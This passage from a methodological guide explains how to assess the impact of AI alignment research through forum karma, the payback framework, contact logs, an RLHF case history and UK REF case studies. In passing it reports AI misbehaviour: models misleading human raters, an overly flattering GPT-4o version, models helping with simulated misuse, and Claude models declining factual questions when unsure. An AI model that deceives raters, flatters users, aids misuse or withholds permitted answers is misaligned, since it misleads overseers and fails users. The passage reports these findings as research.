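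On both forums, readers can vote posts up or down with an ordinary or a strong vote, and the total is called *karma*. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so a strong vote from a long-established user can be worth around ten ordinary votes from newcomers. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, but they have a separate Alignment Forum score that only its approved members affect. The invented detector group's post might reach 150 karma on LessWrong and 40 on the Alignment Forum.

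Karma mostly measures how much readers liked a post when it was new. LessWrong shows popular recent posts more prominently, so early votes bring more readers, who cast more votes. A post that appears on a busy day can miss out on early votes, whatever its quality.

The site's annual Review is an attempt to correct for this. Each December, users nominate, review and then vote on posts from the previous calendar year, so nearly every post is at least a year old. In past rounds, each voter has had a fixed budget of points, and stronger votes have used disproportionately more of it. A vote of strength 1 has used 1 point, a vote of strength 4 has used 10, and a vote of strength 9 has used 45. Voters therefore have to decide which few posts they care about most, whereas ordinary karma votes don't draw on a budget.

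The Review is better evidence than karma of lasting influence among alignment researchers, since voters have had time to see whether anyone built on an idea or refuted it. But it covers fewer posts, because many never reach the final vote, and a missing score may mean only that nobody nominated the post. Alignment posts also compete with LessWrong essays on every other subject. The two measures are not independent, since the voters belong to the community that gave out the karma and can see the karma totals.

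Neither vote shows whether an AI company changed its practices. A company engineer who adopts the detector but never logs in does not affect either vote.

### Collecting the data for one agenda

An assessor first needs a list of the agenda's work. *Methodology* describes how a 2025 review of technical AI safety drew on all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts about AI, preprints that matched certain keywords, and the papers of about 120 researchers. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links for relevance, but it made systematic omissions, so the reviewers went through the links again by hand and included about 800. For a single agenda, the assessor can start with a few known works and follow the links to and from them.

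Next, the assessor should group the versions of each piece of work. The detector might exist as a preprint, a forum post, an announcement on the group's website and a thread on X. Altmetric counts a post on X only if it links directly to the paper, so if most people share the announcement, the paper's score will be far too low. The assessor should record karma points and posts on X in separate columns instead of adding them together, because they are different units.

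For each version, the assessor records the karma, the number of votes and comments, any Review result, the mentions on each platform, and the date of collection. The date matters because karma keeps changing, and the Review brings new readers to old posts. Comparing early karma with later results requires saving the early figures when they appear.

As with citations, the assessor then compares each item with others of the same kind from the same quarter. Someone also reads the comments and mentions to see who used the work and who only shared a link. This takes a few days for a small research agenda, and without it the assessor can't interpret the totals.

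### Why a high count can mislead

Voters on alignment forums share many assumptions, so they favor work that fits those assumptions. Research that university engineers or company staff find useful may get little karma if it doesn't interest regular readers. This is a particular problem when assessing whether an agenda has influenced anyone outside the field.

Author reputation also affects the totals. Stuart Armstrong had written or co-written 154 of the 988 texts that Kirchner and colleagues found on the theoretical foundations of alignment. Regular readers recognize prolific authors and may open or upvote a post because of who wrote it. Comparing a post with the same author's other posts is a partial check on whether readers responded to this particular work.

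Controversy inflates mention counts. *Analysis of the Highest Altmetrics-scored Articles in Emergency Medicine Journals* includes a report on two doctors who developed heart inflammation after vaccination. The report had 2,868 mentions on X and an Attention Score of 1,430, but no citations in Web of Science. A 2021 paper on ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment also drew a lot of attention. According to Altmetric's *Twitter and the Changing Research Conversation*, some people cited it to argue that the drug worked, but far more used it as evidence of a conspiracy. An alignment paper with an alarming claim about a well-known model could spread the same way. Karma can hide controversy, since downvotes cancel upvotes. A post with 60 points for and 50 against shows the same total as one with 10 points for and none against.

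Karma is also easier to manipulate than one would expect from the manifesto. Priem and colleagues relied on large amounts of data from many sources to reveal fraud, but an alignment post may receive only a few dozen votes. If ten colleagues of the author each cast a strong vote worth 6 points, they add 60 karma. An assessor can't discover this from the page because it doesn't show who voted. The colleagues may even be voting sincerely, but Goodhart's law would apply as soon as a funder rewarded karma.

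Some of the most important discussion leaves no public record. Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment researchers also share ideas through semi-public manuscripts and instant messages. The 2025 review mostly left out private documents and chat servers, and Altmetric can't track private forums or email. Staff at an AI company might discuss the detector for weeks on an internal channel and adopt it while its public counts stay at zero. Low public counts are therefore weak evidence that nobody uses a piece of work.

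### Finding early users

Because of these problems, altmetrics are a poor basis for ranking groups or dividing a budget. They are more useful for finding out who has started to use recent work. If researchers from three other organizations report within two months that they have run the detector on their own models, the assessor learns of uses that may not appear in citations for another year. The comments may also describe failed attempts to reproduce the result, which are rarely published as papers.

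Posts and comments can also help an assessor decide whom to interview, because they usually carry a name or username. An assessor could contact everyone who described using the detector and ask what they changed as a result. People who post in public are not typical users, so the assessor should also ask them who else uses the work. That may lead to company staff who never comment on forums.

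## Tracing research from funding to benefit with the payback framework

After identifying who uses a piece of research, an assessor still has to find out what they did with it and whether anyone benefited. With the *payback framework*, the assessor follows a project from the choice of topic to its final effects and sorts the benefits into five categories. Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney of Brunel University in London developed it in the 1990s. Government ministers had wanted to know what return they were getting on health research, according to *The impact of Payback research* (Henshall, 2011). Despite its name, the framework doesn't express benefits in money. *Research impact* (Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues, 2016), a review that Hanney co-wrote, calls it the most widely used approach, with 27 of 110 published impact assessments applying it.

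### The stages and the categories

The framework divides a project's history into seven stages, numbered 0 to 6, with two *interfaces* where researchers deal with people outside the project. The table applies the framework to a trial of treatments for depression, a case study in *An assessment of the impact of the NHS Health Technology Assessment Programme* (Hanney, Buxton and colleagues, 2007). The programme funds research on whether treatments work and are worth their cost to England's National Health Service (NHS).

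| Stage | What the assessor records | The depression trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Topic identification | Why the question seemed worth studying | Depression was common, and interest in counseling was growing |
| Interface A: specification, selection and commissioning | Who shaped the project, and why the funder chose it | The programme called for proposals and accepted the team's |
| 1. Inputs | Money, staff and existing knowledge | £427,000 |
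| 2. Research process | What the team did, and with whom | 464 patients at 24 practices had counseling, cognitive behavior therapy or a family doctor's usual care |
| 3. Primary outputs | Publications, trained staff | A report and a series of journal articles |
| Interface B: dissemination | How the findings reached possible users | Over 20,000 downloads of the report |
| 4. Secondary outputs | Policies, guidelines and products that draw on the work | Several national guidelines cited the main article |
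| 5. Adoption | Changes in what practitioners and the public do | Counseling increased, but it was already increasing before the trial |
| 6. Final outcomes | Better health, savings | Possibly faster recovery for many patients, though in the trial the advantage had gone after a year |

Projects don't always move through the stages in order, so the model includes feedback loops. Members of the depression team, for example, went on to review how patients' preferences affect trials. At Interface A, an assessor can also gather evidence about the counterfactual by recording what other researchers were already doing when the funder chose the project.

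The five categories are:

- *knowledge production*, mainly publications;
- *research targeting and capacity building*, such as trained researchers and better-aimed later studies;
- *informing policy and product development*, for example through clinical guidelines or diagnostic tests;
- *health and health sector benefits*, including cheaper or fairer care as well as better health;
- *broader economic benefits*, such as exports or fewer lost working days.

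### How assessors gather and score the evidence

*The 'Payback Framework' explained* (Donovan and Hanney, 2011) says the framework gives assessors a common structure, so that they record comparable information about every project. Assessors usually start with the funder's files, which are often incomplete. The NHS programme's files missed about a quarter of its researchers' peer-reviewed articles. A questionnaire to every lead researcher fills some of the gaps cheaply, but the answers are the researchers' own claims.

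The assessors write case studies for a smaller sample of projects. They interview the lead researcher and, if they can, collaborators, competitors and users. They also read the documents the researcher claims to have influenced. Case studies take much more work, and Greenhalgh and colleagues doubt that every funder can afford them for every project.

How evaluators choose a sample of grants affects what they can conclude. The Arthritis Research Campaign, a large UK medical charity, commissioned an evaluation of 16 of its grants to learn which kinds of funding worked best. *Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects* describes this evaluation as one of the framework's early applications. The evaluators picked the grants deliberately, which is a sensible way to study how research produces benefits because a random sample might miss the few projects that produce most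 of them. But the 16 grants can't show how often the charity's grants produced benefits. Later evaluators therefore drew random samples within categories, such as large and small grants.

A panel can then score the case studies. In Project Retrosight, the study of heart and stroke research, nine panelists rated each project in each category from 0 to 9, where 0 meant no payback, 1 the least among the projects and 9 the most. They first rated the projects separately, then met for two days to discuss the largest disagreements and rated them again. Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, wanted the meeting to remove disagreements that came from misreading the evidence and keep those that came from different value judgments. They used the median rating.

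### What the evaluations found

The evaluators of the NHS programme sent a questionnaire to the leaders of 204 projects, and 133 replied. Of these, 73% said their project had already influenced policy, and 42% said it had changed behavior, such as how doctors treat patients (Raftery, Hanney and colleagues, 2009, *Assessing the impact of England’s National Health Service R&D Health Technology Assessment*). Researchers who didn't reply tended to have fewer publications. If none of their projects had influenced policy, the share for all 204 projects would be 48%. The evaluators also left out ten projects that the programme had discontinued, which an assessor interested in failures would want to include.

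The projects most likely to influence policy had a customer waiting for the results. Of the researchers who had written reports for NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to use, 96% claimed to have influenced policy. In the 16 case studies, most of the high-impact projects either had such a customer or came from a team that had prepared its proposal before the programme asked for one.

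Two evaluators separately scored each of the 16 projects, first from the files and questionnaires and again after the interviews. Their scores agreed well both times, and the later scores were reasonably close to the earlier ones. Hanney and colleagues concluded that most researchers had not exaggerated. This check is limited because much of the new information came from the same researchers, although the evaluators also read the documents the researchers mentioned. Even with interviews, the case studies produced little evidence about what doctors did differently, and less about patients' health.

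The evaluators also had a stake in the results. The programme commissioned the study, Raftery had become director of the center that managed it, and Buxton and Hanney had invented the framework. They disclosed all this, and an independent advisory group supervised them.

Project Retrosight started from 1,347 grants that funders in Australia, Canada and the UK awarded between 1989 and 1993. Wooding and colleagues chose 29 for case studies, mostly at random within groups defined by country, grant size, type of research and a rough first estimate of payback.

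| Category | Projects with some benefit (of 29) | Mean rating, basic research | Mean rating, clinical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production | 29 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Research targeting and capacity building | 29 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Informing policy and product development | 23 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Health and health sector benefits | 19 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Broader economic benefits | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

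Basic research scored higher on academic benefits, while clinical research scored higher on policy and health benefits. Wooding and colleagues note that basic research usually takes longer to reach patients, so even 15 to 20 years may have been too short to show its health benefits.

The ratings for knowledge production correlated only weakly with those for health benefits (0.12). With 29 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5, so the two may still be related. Even so, an assessor can't assume that a project with excellent papers also helped patients.

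Wooding and colleagues also looked for features that successful projects shared. Among clinical projects, all five with high ratings for benefits outside academia had involved practitioners or patients, compared with two of the four with low ratings. All five also had leaders who had thought through how others might apply the results, compared with one of the four. By their test, chance alone would produce a gap like the first about one time in six and a gap like the second about one in twenty. They examined many features, so a few such gaps would probably appear even if none of them mattered.

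The panelists' first ratings agreed fairly well. But all nine read the same case studies, so their agreement doesn't show that the case studies were accurate. To check accuracy, the team had at least one outside expert review each case study, and two or more experts reviewed most of them.

### Rewriting the categories for alignment research

*Supporting evidence-informed policy*, a 2026 study of how Thailand decides which medicines to pay for, kept all five categories but redefined each to fit that setting. The version below does the same for alignment research.

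| Original category | Category for alignment research | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production | Findings and methods that other researchers can use, including negative results | Papers, forum posts and code; independent replications |
| Research targeting and capacity building | Training for newcomers, shared tools, better-aimed later research | Career histories; follow-on grants; other groups' reasons for changing their plans |
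| Informing policy and product development | Changes in how AI companies train, test or release models, or in government rules | Descriptions of the procedure before and after; confirmation from the staff who changed it |
| Health and health sector benefits | Change in the risk of harm from AI systems | For common failures, how often similar models fail with and without the technique; for catastrophic harm, an argument with its assumptions stated |
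| Broader economic benefits | Economic effects of more reliable AI | Usage, revenue or savings, compared with an estimate of what they would have been otherwise |

The health category becomes "change in the risk of harm" because research can raise the risk as well as lower it. Assessors can measure the effect on everyday failures, such as wrong or abusive answers. For catastrophic harm, they must rely on early measurements that stand in for the outcome, and these have their own problems.

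The economic category needs the most care. A commercial product from medical research is normally a benefit, but commercial success in AI can attract investment that speeds up the development of dangerous systems. The same growth could then count as a benefit in the fifth category and a harm in the fourth, so an assessor shouldn't add the categories into a total.

### Learning from human preferences, stage by stage

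*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. It began as alignment research and became part of commercial chatbots. Much of the public account of its early history comes from *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Paul Christiano led much of this work at OpenAI, so an assessor should treat his post like a lead researcher's answers to a questionnaire and check it with other people.

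Christiano first wrote about the topic in 2015 (stage 0). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected basic versions to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action has good consequences, but he wanted a working version so researchers could study the failures and fix them. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought the basic method was impractical, which is useful evidence about what would have happened without his work.

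No outside funder commissioned the project, so project selection (interface A) took place in a conversation within OpenAI. Christiano considered testing the method with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. Only OpenAI could report what the work cost (stage 1, inputs).

In the experiments (stage 2), people watched pairs of short video clips of an AI agent and chose the clip they preferred in each pair. A second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to act in ways that the reward model scored highly. The main primary output (stage 3) was a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. An attempt in mid-2017 to apply the method to a language model failed, and an assessor could learn about it only from the people involved.

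The method reached its users mostly through staff who worked together (interface B). One of Christiano's colleagues started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. After a second project made the method nearly ready for products, some team members formed a separate team to put it into production.

The secondary outputs (stage 4) were language models that OpenAI sold, followed in late 2022 by ChatGPT. Adoption (stage 5) was fast. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release.

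The framework works well for RLHF up to this point. RLHF scores highly on knowledge because many later researchers built on it or studied its flaws. It also scores highly on capacity because the teams gained experience and built software they could use for other alignment methods. It is undoubtedly used in products.

How much the products owe to RLHF is less clear. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano considered the improvement real but modest. The two models may also have had different training data. Because text-davinci-002 had learned from human ratings too, comparing them can't show what a model without any human feedback would have been like.

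### When people dispute whether the research helped

The framework is hard to apply at stage 6 because people disagree about whether RLHF lowered or raised the overall risk from AI. Christiano thinks the early work was valuable because researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has solved the basic ones, and because several more ambitious proposals use the same components as RLHF. RLHF also makes it easier to create realistic examples of failure, such as a model that misleads the people who rate it.

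He thought the harm was small. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other researchers would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under Christiano's post. He thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of that. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. Habryka explained that he was comparing it with all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5%.

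They still disagreed about what the money did. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) 1 to 4 weeks closer. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the money to go to the companies working most directly on such systems and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano's estimate of a few days and Habryka's of 8 to 16 weeks, which both men described as guesses, are not directly comparable. Christiano's covers one person's work over four years, including work on language models without RLHF, while Habryka's covers the whole of ChatGPT. If half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, Habryka's range implies 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF itself.

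Habryka also complained that some people who worked on RLHF had claimed both that their work made a difference and that others would have done it anyway. Both claims can be true if the work made RLHF arrive earlier, but then the same head start has to count for both benefits and harms. If other companies would have developed RLHF two years later, its developers deserve credit for the alignment research and blame for the commercial use that happened in those two years because of their work.

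Another commenter argued that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they would not. Christiano replied that doing things earlier matters, and that harm has to be weighed against benefit. The argument he found most convincing against a large benefit was that the alignment methods meant to build on RLHF mostly didn't work on the models of the time, so researchers could have waited.

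Some critics think the approach will fail for systems much more capable than people, which would mean that most of the benefits aren't real. Christiano agreed that this would be a strong objection if true, but thought the evidence left the question open.

### Recording a disputed effect

Retrosight's scale has no negative numbers, so research that raised the risk of harm would get a 0, the same as research that had no effect. An assessor could extend the scale to cover −9 to 9, but a single score would still hide disagreement among panelists. If five panelists gave RLHF a 4 and four gave it a −6, the median would be 4 and the mean would be slightly below zero. A funder would think the panel approved if they saw only the median, or that the research hardly mattered if they saw only the mean.

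It is better to record each claimed effect on risk separately, with its evidence and the main reply to it. For RLHF, the record could look like this:

| Claimed effect | Direction | Evidence | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers could start on harder alignment problems sooner | Lowers risk | Later projects that use RLHF or its components | The follow-up methods needed larger models, so little time was gained |
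| Chatbots follow users' intentions and give fewer harmful answers | Lowers risk of everyday harm | Comparisons of models trained with and without RLHF | Other training methods may do nearly as well |
| ChatGPT's success drew investment into AI, leaving less time to prepare | Raises risk | ChatGPT's growth; Google's and Microsoft's response | Other companies would soon have released similar products |
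| Models look safe while deeper problems remain | Raises risk | Arguments about future systems | Without RLHF, companies would have hidden the problems in other ways |

The assessor should record "no effect", "no evidence" and "disputed direction" under different labels, and leave disputed effects out of any total. The panel needs people from both sides of the dispute, since a panel of RLHF researchers might report agreement that doesn't exist in the field. The meeting between Retrosight's two rounds can settle questions of fact, such as how OpenAI trained a particular model. Where panelists still disagree, the assessor should publish their separate ratings and the assumption that divides them, such as how soon another company would have released a product like ChatGPT.

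A funder can use the record to assess new grants even if nobody settles the dispute about the past. A project to make RLHF cheaper would mainly help companies sell more capable chatbots, so its value depends heavily on the third row. A project to find failures that human raters can't see would do less for sales and more for the problem in the fourth row, so people who disagree about the 2017 paper might still agree to fund it.

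## Recording contacts between researchers and the people who use their work

In *Introducing 'productive interactions' in social impact assessment*, Spaapen and van Drooge (2011) proposed that assessors study contacts between researchers and the people who use their work instead of waiting for final effects. In 2019, an assessor who applied the payback framework to RLHF would have found published papers but no products. But they could have seen that RLHF's developers worked at the same company as the people who trained OpenAI's language models, which made later use more likely.

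A contact is a *productive interaction* if it leads users to do something with the research. Spaapen and van Drooge distinguish three kinds, shown here with the invented lie detector:

- *Direct* contacts are between people, in meetings, calls or emails. A company engineer might visit the group to try the detector.
- *Indirect* contacts go through a text or an object, such as a report or a piece of software. The engineer might read the paper and download the code.
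- *Financial* contacts involve money or contributions in kind. The company might give the group free access to its models.

Contacts happen long before final effects, so evaluators can record them while the people involved still remember them and fewer other causes have intervened. De Jong (2015) suggests in *Engaging scientists* that the type and intensity of contacts may reliably predict later benefits.

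### What the case studies found

SIAMPI, a European project that Spaapen coordinated from 2009 to 2011, tried the approach on nanotechnology, computing, health research, and the social sciences and humanities. Barker, Cox and colleagues describe its three steps in *Final report on social impacts of research* (2011). The assessor identifies the main contacts, interviews researchers and users about what changed, and looks for evidence that connects the contacts to the changes.

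One of the clearest successes came from BRASS, a Welsh research center on business and sustainability. Its researchers developed marketing techniques for the Welsh fire services, and Barker and colleagues attribute a decline in grass fires to these techniques. Wet weather also reduces grass fires, so an assessor would want figures from a similar area that didn't use the techniques.

Molas-Gallart and Tang (2011) studied the same center and argued that following contacts deals effectively with the attribution problem. According to Research Impact Canada's *Productive Interactions*, they gave researchers and users separate questionnaires about the setting, the contacts and the results. The method can establish contribution because it shows how the fire services learned of the techniques and what they did with them, but it doesn't show what they would have done if they had never met the researchers.

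In nanotechnology, the SIAMPI team rarely found contacts between researchers and the eventual users of a product, because results first pass through other laboratories and companies. Theoretical alignment research is similar. Its immediate users are other researchers, so an assessor should interview them before approaching AI companies.

In one of four computing projects De Jong describes, new software let a radiologist analyze overnight a set of brain scans that had previously taken half a year. He had been reluctant to try it until he talked to an IT support worker he played field hockey with. The people involved exchanged more than 700 emails but published no joint papers, because work that was new in medical imaging counted as merely applied in computer science. An assessor who counted joint papers would have missed the collaboration.

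In another project, computer scientists used formal logic to find inconsistencies in breast cancer treatment recommendations. They worked closely with an institute responsible for health care quality, which valued the results and decided to improve its own procedures. But the method had little effect on medical practice, partly because few people had the skills to apply it. The lead researcher didn't promote it further because nobody paid or rewarded him to. By contrast, a professor whose research led to successful forensic software kept advising the company that sold it for about ten years.

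De Jong infers that contacts after the research ends are important. This is plausible, but the two projects also differed in other ways. For instance, the professor was a personal friend of the company's owner.

Barker and colleagues found that some research had an impact without any two-way contact, and that well-organized contact didn't guarantee impact. These studies can't establish how often contacts lead to use, because the teams didn't choose their examples at random. De Jong picked his four examples partly because he could reconstruct them in enough detail.

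### How the Dutch evaluate research units

The approach has been influential, especially in the Netherlands. *From 'productive interactions' to 'enabling conditions'* (de Jong, Balaban and Nedeva, 2022) counts more than 200 publications that build on it and reports that Dutch funders use it to explain to applicants what societal impact means. The approach's popularity suggests that people find it helpful for planning, but doesn't show that contacts predict benefits.

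Dutch universities have their research units evaluated about every six years under a national protocol. In the version for 2021 to 2027, an outside committee judges a unit's research quality, societal relevance and future prospects in light of the unit's own aims. The unit describes its work in a self-evaluation and chooses the evidence. The previous version suggested three kinds of evidence of societal relevance: products for people outside academia, use of the products by those people, and signs of recognition from them. Like SIAMPI, the protocol directs attention to what users do, but it doesn't require a unit to log its contacts.

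Judging units by their own aims suits alignment research, because a theory group can name other researchers as its intended users. Letting units choose their evidence is riskier, since they can leave out every contact that had no result.

### A procedure for alignment research

The assessor should use the research group's original plans to list the intended users of its work, then mark any users who appear later as unexpected. Intended users are usually model developers, evaluators or regulators, but the list should name particular teams, such as the people who test new models at one company before release.

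Research Impact Canada criticizes the productive interactions approach as circular. If a contact counts as productive only when it leads users to act, then productive contacts lead to action by definition. An assessor can avoid this by logging every contact before knowing what came of it, then reporting how many led to action. Burghardt (2022), in *Productive interactions/SIAMPI*, points out that the method also lacks a time frame and a clear line between productive and unproductive contacts. For a fast-moving research agenda, the assessor might log two years of contacts and interview users again a year later.

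**Asking users what they changed.** Kalliomäki, Ruoppila and Airaksinen, in *It takes two to tango*, distinguish users who engage with research from users who act on it, and both from an actual change in practice. The interviewer should find out which of these stages each user reached, starting with an open question, such as what the team has changed in its testing and why, and mentioning the detector only afterward. One SIAMPI interviewee learned during the interview that research had influenced them. The interviewer may have uncovered a real influence or suggested one that didn't exist. Starting with an open question makes the latter less likely.

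Assessors should check users' answers against documents such as dated code, test procedures from before and after the contact, and the reports that companies publish with new models. If a user says their team adopted the researchers' detector in March, but the team's code already included a similar one in January, the assessor should ask again.

For the invented detector group, the log might look like this:

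| Contact | Kind | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's engineers downloaded the code and emailed questions | Indirect, then direct | They tried the detector and rejected it because of false alarms | Emails, interview |
| A researcher at Company B mentored a student and co-wrote a paper | Direct | Nothing so far | Interview |
| Company B gave the group access to its models | Financial | The group dropped a planned study of another company's models | Access agreement, old and new research plans |
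| A group member joined Company B | Direct | Company B added the detector to its pre-release tests | Two engineers' accounts, report on the next model |
| The group briefed a regulator | Direct | Unknown | No reply |

Only one of the five contacts changed a user's practice. Company A's rejection is still useful, because the group can learn from it what to fix. In the third row, the company influenced the research, which also counts as a result of contact under SIAMPI.

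The work is affordable for a small agenda. Burghardt describes an assessment of one education project that used eight interviews and the project's documents.

### Joint papers, mentoring, staff moves and shared tools

The 2026 conference count gives the best figures on joint papers. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers, 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. DeepMind led only 42 papers in that count, so its staff contributed to about 65 that others led. Together, the three companies had authors on at most about 10% of the papers.

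A joint paper shows that someone at the company knows the work, but not that the company uses it. The co-author may belong to a research team with no say over how the company trains or releases models, so the assessor should ask whether anyone outside that team has used the result.

Fellowship programs create similar contacts, since company researchers often mentor the fellows. In the count, MATS was credited with leading 48 papers, more than any other organization. But fellowship programs got credit even when only the acknowledgments mentioned them, so MATS's 48 isn't comparable with DeepMind's 42. For each fellowship, the log should record who chose the research question, whether the mentor's team used the result, and where the fellow went next.

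Researchers who change jobs can bring with them methods that nobody has written down. After leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano founded a nonprofit research group and in 2024 joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. To find out what such a move changed, the assessor can compare the new employer's procedures before and after it, then ask colleagues what they would have done otherwise, since the employer might have hired someone with similar skills.

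Shared tools leave more public traces. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Its download count is weak evidence of use, because automated systems also download software. Public code that runs Inspect and company reports that name it are better evidence. The assessor still has to ask users what they would have used instead.

### The joint evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI

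In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. The exercise involved all three kinds of contact because staff from the two companies dealt with each other, each company gave the other access to models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published reports that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure.

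These findings are outputs. To identify outcomes, an assessor would ask each company which tests it added and what it changed in training because of the other's results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released that August, was less prone to flattery and more resistant to misuse. The exercise probably contributed little to this, since GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests. OpenAI had also withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April, so it was already working on flattery. There would be more reason to credit the exercise if either company later adopted one of the other's tests.

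### Contact without benefit, and benefit without contact

Contact with users doesn't always lead to benefits. The breast cancer project had an interested user and close collaboration, but little effect on treatment. In alignment research, even adoption may not be a benefit, as the dispute over RLHF shows. A log of contacts can support a claim about outcomes, but a claim about reduced risk needs a separate argument.

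Contact totals are especially misleading. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes list the organizations that have worked with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. Their chart counts each organization once, and they warn that it doesn't necessarily reflect the amount of work done. A funder who rewarded groups for such a list would encourage them to arrange more meetings.

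Research can also bring benefits without contact. If a company adopts a method from a public paper without telling the research group, the group's log won't include it. An assessor can find some of these cases by working backward, asking a company's staff where each of its current safety tests came from. Research Impact Canada thinks following contacts forward is more productive, but an assessor of alignment research should do both.

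### When researchers, funders and users know one another

In the health case studies, funders who paid for much of an institute's work could dominate its choice of topics. Alignment research has the same problem, and its funders and users overlap more. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Some of the money for alignment research outside the companies therefore comes from people who have had a financial interest in Anthropic, one of the main users of that research. In the conference count, 120 papers credited Moskovitz's main grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy, and 10 credited the next largest philanthropic funder.

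This overlap makes it harder to interpret what users report. Suppose 12 people at AI companies say they use the detector, but nine of them have written papers with the group or trained under its members. Those nine may be telling the truth, but they have reasons to speak well of the work. The assessor should record each user's ties to the group and its funders, and report the results with and without those nine people's answers.

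It also helps to interview people who work with the detector, such as the engineer who runs the tests before each release. They can say how often it finds a problem that other tests miss, and whether anyone has delayed a release because of it.

Close ties can also change which research gets done. A group that depends on a company for model access may avoid studies that would embarrass the company, and the log will still show frequent, friendly contact. The assessor should ask the group which projects it dropped or changed after talking to the company, and who suggested each decision.

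## Writing and grading impact case studies in the UK Research Excellence Framework

An impact case study is a short account, backed by evidence, of one effect of research outside academia. An assessor can write one after finding out which users changed their practice because of the research, and a panel then grades it. UK universities submitted 6,781 case studies to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) in 2021. One, from Cambridge, was about existential risk and included claims about AI.

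### What the grades decide

The UK's four higher education funding bodies ran the REF in 2014 and 2021, and will publish the next results in December 2029. Each university submits its research in up to 34 subject areas, and a panel of experts grades each submission. A *unit* is the group of staff a university submits in one subject. The results guide the distribution of about £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025).

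Panels grade work from one to four stars, and each unit receives a profile showing what percentage of its work earned each grade. Research outputs make up 55% of the result, impact 25% (up from 20% in 2014) and the research environment 20%.

Panels grade impact entirely from case studies, and larger units must submit more. The last column of the table shows the 25% divided by the number of case studies.

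| Full-time equivalent staff | Case studies required | Share of the unit's result resting on each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 1 (or 2 by choice) | 25% (or 12.5%) |
| 10 to 19.99 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 20 to 39.99 | 3 | 8.3% |
| 40 to 59.99 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 60 to 89.99 | 5 | 5% |
| 90 to 119.99 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 120 to 169.99 | 7 | 3.6% |
| 170 or more | 8, plus 1 per additional 50 staff | 3.1% or less |

For a unit of 15 staff, each of its two case studies therefore counts for 12.5% of the result. In 2021, units submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time member of staff. At that rate, 15 people would submit about 38 outputs worth 1.4% each, so one case study would count for as much as eight or nine outputs.

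Suppose the panels give four stars to 40% of this unit's outputs, half of its environment score and one of its two case studies. Its overall share of four-star work is 0.55 × 40 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.25 × 50 = 44.5%. If the second case study also earned four stars, the share would be 57%. If the unit submitted only one case study, the panel would record the missing one as unclassified, the lowest grade.

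The funding bodies use separate formulas to convert these profiles into funding. In England, four-star work has earned four times as much as three-star work, and anything lower has earned nothing. That may change after 2029. Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link* reports that Christopher Smith, the government's choice to run the English funding body, expects a simpler formula to follow the results. Universities are therefore writing case studies without knowing how much funding each star rating will bring.

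### What counts as impact

REF 2029 (2025) defines impact as an effect, change or benefit beyond academia, in almost the same words as the 2014 exercise. The definition includes "the reduction or prevention of harm, risk, cost or other negative effects", so alignment researchers can claim prevented harm as impact.

REF panels consider only effects that took place between 1 August 2020 and 31 July 2028, so a case study can't claim credit for harm that the research is expected to prevent later. An impact can still be at an early stage, as long as some change has happened by the end of that period.

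These two rules are hard to apply together when research lowers the risk of a future catastrophe. The risk falls now, which seems to make the reduction eligible, but the only evidence for it is a forecast. A research group can more easily support a claim that a company changed how it tests models, which the REF also accepts as impact.

Effects on academic research don't count as impact. If three university groups build on the lie detector from the earlier examples, the panel can consider this only when it grades outputs or the research environment. The rule excludes much of what alignment theorists achieve, since most of their users are other researchers. Indirect impact can still count. If a theory group's work informed another university's detector and a company adopted that detector, both universities can claim the adoption.

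### Putting a case study together

The university first picks its strongest examples. It can't submit more than the required number, and the panel doesn't expect the examples to represent the unit's work as a whole. It then fills in a template with these main parts:

| Part | Limit | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | About 100 words | The specific impact |
| Underpinning research | About 600 words | What the researchers found, when, and who did the work |
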